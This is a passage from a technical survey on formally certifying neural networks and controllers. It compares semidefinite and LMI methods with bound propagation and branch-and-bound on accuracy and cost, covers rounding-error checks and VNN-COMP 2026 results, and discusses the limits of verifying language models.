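- In *LMI-Net* (2026), the network designs a linear controller and an invariant ellipsoid for each plant it receives, and a final layer moves its answer into the set that the LMI permits. On plants more unstable than those in training, a network that was only penalised for violations produced an unstable loop in 56.7% of cases. With 1,000 iterations of the final layer, LMI-Net produced none.

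### How much the quadratic constraints lose

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) measured the loss on a pendulum with limited torque by comparing the LMI with a verifier that splits the set of states into small boxes and bounds the known equations directly on each. The table shows the certified area in the plane of angle and angular speed, with the computing time in brackets.

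| Method | Disturbed torque | Torque uncertain by 25% |
|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.16 (0.03 min) | 0.80 (0.03 min) |
| Splitting, same controller and $V$ | 8.2 (9 min) | 6.0 (21 min) |
| Splitting, after training both | 12.5 (32 min) | 8.1 (115 min) |

The first two rows concern the same loop and the same quadratic function $V$, so the factor of 51 between them in the first column comes from replacing the sine, the torque limit and the neurons with quadratic constraints. The splitting method is several hundred times slower, though, and this loop has only four states, two of them in the controller. In the second column, the splitting method still describes the uncertain torque by a quadratic constraint, because that torque has no known equation to bound.

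### When the plant model is wrong

All these proofs concern equations that a real machine never follows exactly. The usual approach is to treat the modeling error as another uncertain component with its own quadratic constraint and multiplier. The same method covers nonlinear plants. In a pendulum example, Yin and colleagues keep a linear model and place the difference $\theta-\sin\theta$ in the sector from 0 to 0.087, which is valid for angles up to 0.73 radians.

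In the one-state example, suppose that the actuator delivers anything between 80% and 120% of the requested control. The error $q$ then satisfies $q^2\le0.04w^2$, and with this second constraint the S-procedure certifies starting states only up to 1.425, down from 1.915. This is again the best possible limit, since an actuator that delivers only 80% can't bring the state back from 1.425.

In their 2024 paper, Junnarkar and colleagues do this for a cart that carries a flexible metal rod. They design the controller using a model of a rigid rod, which needs only two states, and add an error component with gain at most 0.1 to the model. The four-state model of the flexible rod stays within this error bound, so the guarantee for the uncertain rigid model also covers it.

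They could choose 0.1 because they knew the flexible model. For a real machine, someone has to estimate the bound from measurements, and the certificate is only as reliable as that estimate. A larger bound is safer but shrinks the certified region or makes a certificate impossible. The controller can also run in a way the model doesn't cover. This certificate assumes that the control changes continuously, while the simulations hold it constant between time steps, and the paper notes that the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

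## Computing certificates for large networks

A DeepSDP or LipSDP certificate is a matrix with a row and a column for each neuron. For 10,000 neurons it has 100 million entries, which take up 800 megabytes at 8 bytes each. A laptop can store a matrix of this size, but finding the multipliers is harder.

An interior-point solver improves the multipliers in steps. At each step, it solves a system of linear equations with one unknown per multiplier, so for $m$ multipliers it stores $m^2$ coefficients and performs about $m^3$ operations. For a network of 10,000 neurons with four multipliers per neuron, $m$ is 40,000 and the coefficients take up 12.8 gigabytes, which fits on a server. With one multiplier for every pair of neurons, $m$ is about 50 million and the coefficients take up 20 million gigabytes.

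*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) gives growth rates that match the second case. For $n$ neurons, memory grows like $n^4$ and time like $n^6$. The work on the matrix grows like $n^3$ per step. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies the time by between 8 and 64.

Computing a certificate is slow even for modest networks. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) timed the lifted relaxation at 329 minutes per image on a six-core processor, for a digit classifier with one layer of 500 neurons. If the time grew only with the cube of the matrix size, a layer of 10,000 neurons would take about 135 days per image.

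### Splitting the matrix along the layers

Much of a LipSDP matrix is zero, because each layer interacts only with the layers next to it. A small example shows how this helps:

$$x_1^2+2x_1x_2+2x_2^2+2x_2x_3+x_3^2=(x_1+x_2)^2+(x_2+x_3)^2.$$

No term on the left contains both $x_1$ and $x_3$, so we can divide the coefficient of $x_2^2$ between two smaller expressions and check separately that each is nonnegative. A theorem on sparse matrices guarantees that such a split exists whenever the whole expression is nonnegative, if the pattern of nonzero entries is *chordal* (every cycle of four or more linked variables has a link between two variables that are not consecutive in the cycle).

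*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* proves that LipSDP has such a pattern, with one block for each pair of neighbouring layers, so splitting the matrix leaves the bound unchanged. The largest test network had 49 hidden layers of 50 neurons and random weights. Its matrix of 2,452 rows splits into 49 matrices with at most 100 rows each, which cuts the sum of the cubed sizes by a factor of about 300. The real saving is smaller, because the solver must also compute how to divide the entries that two blocks share, which adds 1,275 unknowns for each shared layer.

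Splitting the matrix into smaller blocks helps when a network is deep, but not when it is wide. The digit classifier with 500 neurons has only one hidden layer, so its single block is the whole matrix. Splitting also relies on zeros in the matrix, and constraints that couple neurons in distant layers replace those zeros with nonzero entries. These constraints tightened DeepSDP the most.

### One layer at a time

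We can also treat the layer number as time and pass a quadratic function from layer to layer, much like a Lyapunov function. Let $p$ be the change in one layer's output and $w$ the change in the next, with $v=W_kp$. Starting from $X_0=I$, we look for a matrix $X_k$ and multipliers $t_i\ge0$ with

$$p^\top X_{k-1}p+2\sum_it_iw_i(w_i-v_i)\ \ge\ w^\top X_kw\quad\text{for all }p,w.$$

After the last hidden layer, any $\gamma$ with $\gamma^2X_L\succeq C^\top C$ is a Lipschitz bound, because adding the inequalities cancels all the intermediate terms. Pauli and colleagues use this kind of recursion for their convolutional and residual networks.

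If we search for all the $X_k$ and multipliers together, we lose nothing compared with LipSDP. The ECLipsE methods save more time by fixing each layer's multipliers before moving on to the next. For given multipliers, with $T$ the diagonal matrix of the $t_i$, the best choice is

$$X_k=2T-TW_kX_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top T.$$

The largest matrix is then only as big as the widest layer, and the time grows in proportion to depth.

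The loss comes from choosing multipliers without taking the later layers into account. One simple rule gives every neuron in a layer the same multiplier, $t=1/\|W_kX_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top\|$. The resulting bound is never worse than the product of norms. For the earlier network $\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5$, the rule gives $t=\tfrac12$ and a bound of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, between LipSDP's 1 and the product's 2. The better choice, $t=1$, works because the output layer subtracts one neuron from the other, but the rule sets $t$ before using that layer's weights.

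### Searching without the matrix

Dathathri and colleagues use the same lifted relaxation as Raghunathan and colleagues but a different solver. Their method works because any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, even if the resulting matrix is not positive semidefinite.

Suppose we have an interval for every neuron and rescale all variables to lie between $-1$ and 1. Let $z$ contain the constant 1 and the $N$ variables, let $H=H_f+\sum y_iH_i$, and let $-\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $H$, with $\lambda>0$. At every permitted point,

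$$f\ \ge\ z^\top Hz\ \ge\ -\lambda\|z\|^2\ \ge\ -\lambda(N+1).$$

Adding $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry makes the matrix positive semidefinite but loosens the bound by $\lambda(N+1)$. Dathathri and colleagues also give each constraint $z_j^2\le1$ its own multiplier, so the shift only has to remove the negative eigenvalues that remain after those multipliers are applied.

With the matrix condition gone, the search only has to keep the multipliers nonnegative. An eigenvector $u$ for the smallest eigenvalue shows which multipliers to change. If $u^\top H_iu>0$, then $u$ violates constraint $i$, and raising $y_i$ raises the eigenvalue. An iterative method can find $u$ using only products of $H$ with vectors, each of which takes about as much work as running the network forwards and backwards. The program never stores $H$, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and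 it can run on graphics processors.

We can stop the search at any time and still have a valid bound, though a looser one. On a convolutional digit classifier trained on adversarial examples, the method certified 88% of images against changes of 0.1 per pixel, compared with 1% for linear programming. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it certified 40% against changes of $2/255$, compared with 6% for linear programming. The method also handles claims that are quadratic in the outputs, and the researchers used it to bound how much a generative network's images can change when its input changes slightly.

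Zhang and colleagues instead save memory in the lifted program by writing the matrix as $Z=YY^\top$, where $Y$ has only two columns. For 10,000 rows, that means storing 20,000 numbers instead of 50 million. $Z$ is also automatically positive semidefinite. However, the problem is no longer convex, so a local solver may stop too early and report an overly optimistic bound. They accept the result only if they can find multipliers that confirm it. Many sets of multipliers can fit the same solution, so they run a second search for the set that makes the smallest eigenvalue of the certificate matrix as large as possible. In their tests, the solution time grew about linearly with network size, while the interior-point method's time grew cubically.

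### Many small conditions in place of a large one

Maleki and colleagues drop the condition on the whole matrix and keep it only for selected $2\times2$ pieces. If $\eta$ stands for the product $x_ix_j$, and $\xi$ and $\zeta$ stand for the two squares, the condition is

$$\eta^2\le\xi\zeta,\qquad\xi,\zeta\ge0.$$

This is a *second-order cone* constraint, which solvers handle much faster than a large matrix inequality. The method also adds the triangle around each ReLU graph. For each selected product, it adds four linear inequalities, obtained by multiplying the bounds on the two factors. It selects at most 32 products per hidden layer, mostly for neurons that can switch between active and inactive and strongly affect the class under test.

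In the three-sign example, using the smaller cones gives only $x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3\ge-3$, because setting all three products $x_ix_j$ to $-1$ and all squares to 1 satisfies every $2\times2$ condition. The full matrix condition improves the lower bound to $-\tfrac32$.

On the digit classifier with 500 neurons, the cone method certified 52% of images in 19 seconds each. The full semidefinite relaxation certified 86% and linear programming 12%. Maleki and colleagues also combine the three methods. For each wrong class, they try linear programming, then the cone method, then the semidefinite program, stopping when one succeeds. With a faster version of the last step, the combination certified the same 86% in 45 minutes per image instead of 329. Their largest network, a classifier for CIFAR-10, has about 25,000 neurons, but they tested it only for changes of 0.001 per pixel.

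### Bound propagation and branching

The strongest competitors use much simpler bounds and compute many of them. *Linear bound propagation* puts each ReLU graph between two straight lines. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron by whichever line keeps the bound valid, until only a linear function of the input remains. The minimum of that function over a box or a ball has an explicit formula. The verifier α,β-CROWN does this on graphics processors and adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to improve the bound.

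If the bound is too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into two cases, one where a chosen neuron is always on and one where it is always off. Each case has one fewer nonlinear neuron, and the program repeats the process on any case it can't settle. This *branch-and-bound* search eventually gives an exact answer, but the number of cases can double with every neuron that can switch.

*Mixed-integer programming* leaves the splitting to a general-purpose solver. For a neuron with input between $l<0$ and $u>0$, it adds a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1 and requires

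$$w\ge0,\qquad w\ge v,\qquad w\le ua,\qquad w\le v-l(1-a).$$

This forces $w=v$ when $a=1$ and $w=0$ when $a=0$. The formulation is exact, but the search can be slow. Raghunathan and colleagues note that early exact verifiers could need hours for one input to a network with about 100 hidden neurons. Better preprocessing has since made the search much faster, and α,β-CROWN itself uses a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks.

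### Where semidefinite bounds win

Bound propagation treats neurons one by one, which suits a box of inputs. It is much less accurate for a ball, where a large change in one input leaves less room for changes in the others. Take $w_1=\max(0,x_1)$ and $w_2=\max(0,x_2)$ with $x_1^2+x_2^2\le1$. The largest value of $w_1+w_2$ is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Bound propagation first encloses the disc in a square and uses $w_i\le\tfrac12(x_i+1)$ for each neuron, so

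$$w_1+w_2\ \le\ \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+1,$$

which can reach 1.71 on the disc.

*SDP-CROWN* keeps the slopes and improves the constant. Since $w_i-\tfrac12x_i=\tfrac12|x_i|$, the constant only has to exceed $\tfrac12(|x_1|+|x_2|)$ on the disc. A single multiplier for the ball constraint proves that $1/\sqrt2$ is enough:

$$\frac1{\sqrt2}-\tfrac12\big(|x_1|+|x_2|\big)+\frac1{2\sqrt2}\big(x_1^2+x_2^2-1\big)=\frac1{2\sqrt2}\sum_{i=1}^2\Big(|x_i|-\frac1{\sqrt2}\Big)^2 .$$

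The bound is now exactly $\sqrt2$. With $n$ such neurons the constant falls from $n/2$ to $\sqrt n/2$.

The general formula covers any ball $\|x-\hat x\|\le\rho$ and any weights $c_i$. For every choice of slopes $s_i$ and every $\lambda>0$,

$$\sum_ic_i\max(0,x_i)\ \ge\ \sum_is_ix_i-\frac\lambda2\big(\rho^2-\|\hat x\|^2\big)-\frac1{2\lambda}\sum_i\phi_i^2,$$

where $\phi_i=\min(c_i-s_i-\lambda\hat x_i,\ s_i+\lambda\hat x_i,\ 0)$. To derive it, add the ball constraint with multiplier $\lambda/2$ and minimise over each $x_i$ separately, first for positive and then for negative values. The whole layer needs only one new number, $\lambda$, which the verifier adjusts along with the slopes.

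The next table compares the methods on the same networks and 200 images, for changes of limited Euclidean length. It shows the share of images that each method certified, with the time per image in brackets. The attack column gives an upper limit on the share any method could certify.

| Network | Attack limit | SDP-CROWN | Branch-and-bound (β-CROWN) | Product of norms | Full semidefinite relaxation |
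|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 36% (302 s) | 29% | 53% (0.3 h) |
| Digits, large convolutional | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% (307 s) | 77% | too slow |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 52.5% | 43.5% (9 s) | 17.5% (146 s) | 33% | too slow |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 5% (289 s) | 47.5% | too slow |

The last network has 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. The researchers say that full semidefinite methods become impractical at roughly 10,000 neurons. On the smallest network, the full relaxation did best, coming within one percentage point of the attack limit. Branching with extra cutting planes also beat SDP-CROWN there, with 41%.

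The researchers had retrained all these networks to keep the product of norms small, which favours methods suited to Euclidean changes. Even the product of norms beat branching on all three convolutional networks. On the networks where LipSDP finished, it was at most two percentage points better than the product, so its extra computation improved the results little for networks trained this way.

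### Where they do not

The advantage mostly disappears when the change to each pixel is limited separately. Maleki and colleagues compared their cone method with α,β-CROWN on convolutional networks that had been trained to be easy to certify. At radii no larger than those used in training, the shares of images the two methods certified were always within three percentage points of each other, on samples of 200 or 300 images. The cone method usually certified slightly more, but on CIFAR-10 it averaged 305 seconds per image against 120 for α,β-CROWN, which ran on an old graphics card with a time limit. At a larger radius, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on two networks. The cone method finished but certified only 7% to 8% of the images, while the upper limit that attacks set on the certifiable share was above 30%.

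The 88% that Dathathri and colleagues reached is harder to compare with the results of newer methods, because they compared their method with linear programming in 2020, before α,β-CROWN could branch on neurons.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. None of the tools' descriptions mentions semidefinite programming. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck, which combines bound propagation, branching and mixed-integer programming, came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

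Nobody entered a semidefinite method in the competition, so the results don't show that one would have lost. Most of the problems also give each input its own range, the setting that suits bound propagation best. But some of the networks are far too large for any full semidefinite program, the largest being an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

Branching doesn't settle every problem either. While preparing a benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six image classifiers that he had trained for certification, and it failed to settle 5% of the problems within 1,000 seconds each. Training for certification also lowers accuracy on unchanged images. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to $8/255$ per pixel, the standard classifier trained this way labelled only 57% of unchanged images correctly and had certificates for 35%.

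### Rounding errors

A solver stops when its conditions hold up to a small tolerance, so the matrix it returns is often not quite positive semidefinite. Even a small violation can support a false claim. In the first worked example, where $x^2\le1$ and the aim was to prove $x\le d$, suppose the solver returns $y=0.5$ and $d=0.999$. The matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix}0.499&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{bmatrix},$$

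and its smallest eigenvalue is about $-0.0005$. A loose tolerance would accept it, although $x$ can be 1.

The eigenvalue shift corrects this. Here $\|(1,x)\|^2\le2$ and the negative eigenvalue is $-0.00050025$, so we must add twice its size to $d$. The corrected bound is $x\le1.0000005$, which is true. In a network with 10,000 variables scaled to lie between $-1$ and 1, an eigenvalue of $-10^{-6}$ loosens the bound by about 0.01. This is harmless if the correct class leads by 0.5, but not if it leads by only 0.005.

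The eigenvalue calculation must also be reliable. Iterative methods approach the smallest eigenvalue from above, so if they stop early, a matrix with a negative eigenvalue can appear positive semidefinite. A safer final check is a *Cholesky factorisation*, which writes a matrix as $LL^\top$ and fails if the matrix is not positive definite. If we first subtract a small multiple of the identity, larger than the known bound on the rounding error, a successful factorisation proves that the original matrix is positive semidefinite. For 10,000 rows this takes about $3\times10^{11}$ operations, typically less than a minute on an ordinary computer.

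For small problems we can avoid rounding errors by replacing the multipliers with nearby fractions and doing the factorisation in exact arithmetic. We usually have to weaken $d$ slightly first, because at the best provable bound the matrix has a zero eigenvalue, and almost any change to the multipliers can make that eigenvalue negative. The fractions grow longer during the calculation, which makes this method slow for large matrices.

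These checks cover only the matrix. The constraints need their own proof, as the coupling error in LipSDP showed, and here that includes the neurons' intervals, which usually come from a separate program. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. Ladner and colleagues describe how this makes counterexamples hard to judge. Under the 2026 scoring rules, an input had to satisfy its limits exactly. If the network's output then fell short of the required violation by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool still received its points, but the result could not be used to prove another tool wrong.

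The competition recorded one wrong or unsupported answer for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and 955 for a new tool with a bug in its output. Tools must supply any counterexample they find, but when they report a proof, they don't yet have to supply anything that others can check. The organisers want to require checkable proofs in the long term, and S-procedure certificates can already be checked by others.

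### Language models

The largest network in the SDP-CROWN comparison has 2.47 million parameters. Moonshot's 2025 language model Kimi K2 has about a trillion, or 400,000 times as many. The image classifier with 138 million parameters is about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, but it has no attention layers. The competition's benchmark for attention-based image classifiers has two networks, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the designers simplified both to make verification feasible.

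*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes certified bounds on attention in the first two layers of the language model GPT-2 for small changes around given inputs. The first layer takes about one second per input. The method uses *zonotopes*, sets formed by applying a linear map to a box, rather than semidefinite programs. It does not bound the text that the model produces.

The other obstacle is specifying which inputs the proof should cover, and faster computers would not remove it. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try them all. To do better, a verifier needs a set of inputs with a structure it can use. A ball around the vectors that represent a sentence has such a structure, but most points in the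 ball correspond to no text, and a paraphrase may lie far outside it. The same paper argues against forcing a small Lipschitz constant on the whole model, because this prevents attention from switching sharply from one word to another, which some tasks require.

For one benchmark in the competition, the designers took questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, generated variants of each with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn every variant into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box around those lists. The proof applies only to the classifier on that box, so it doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers or a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.
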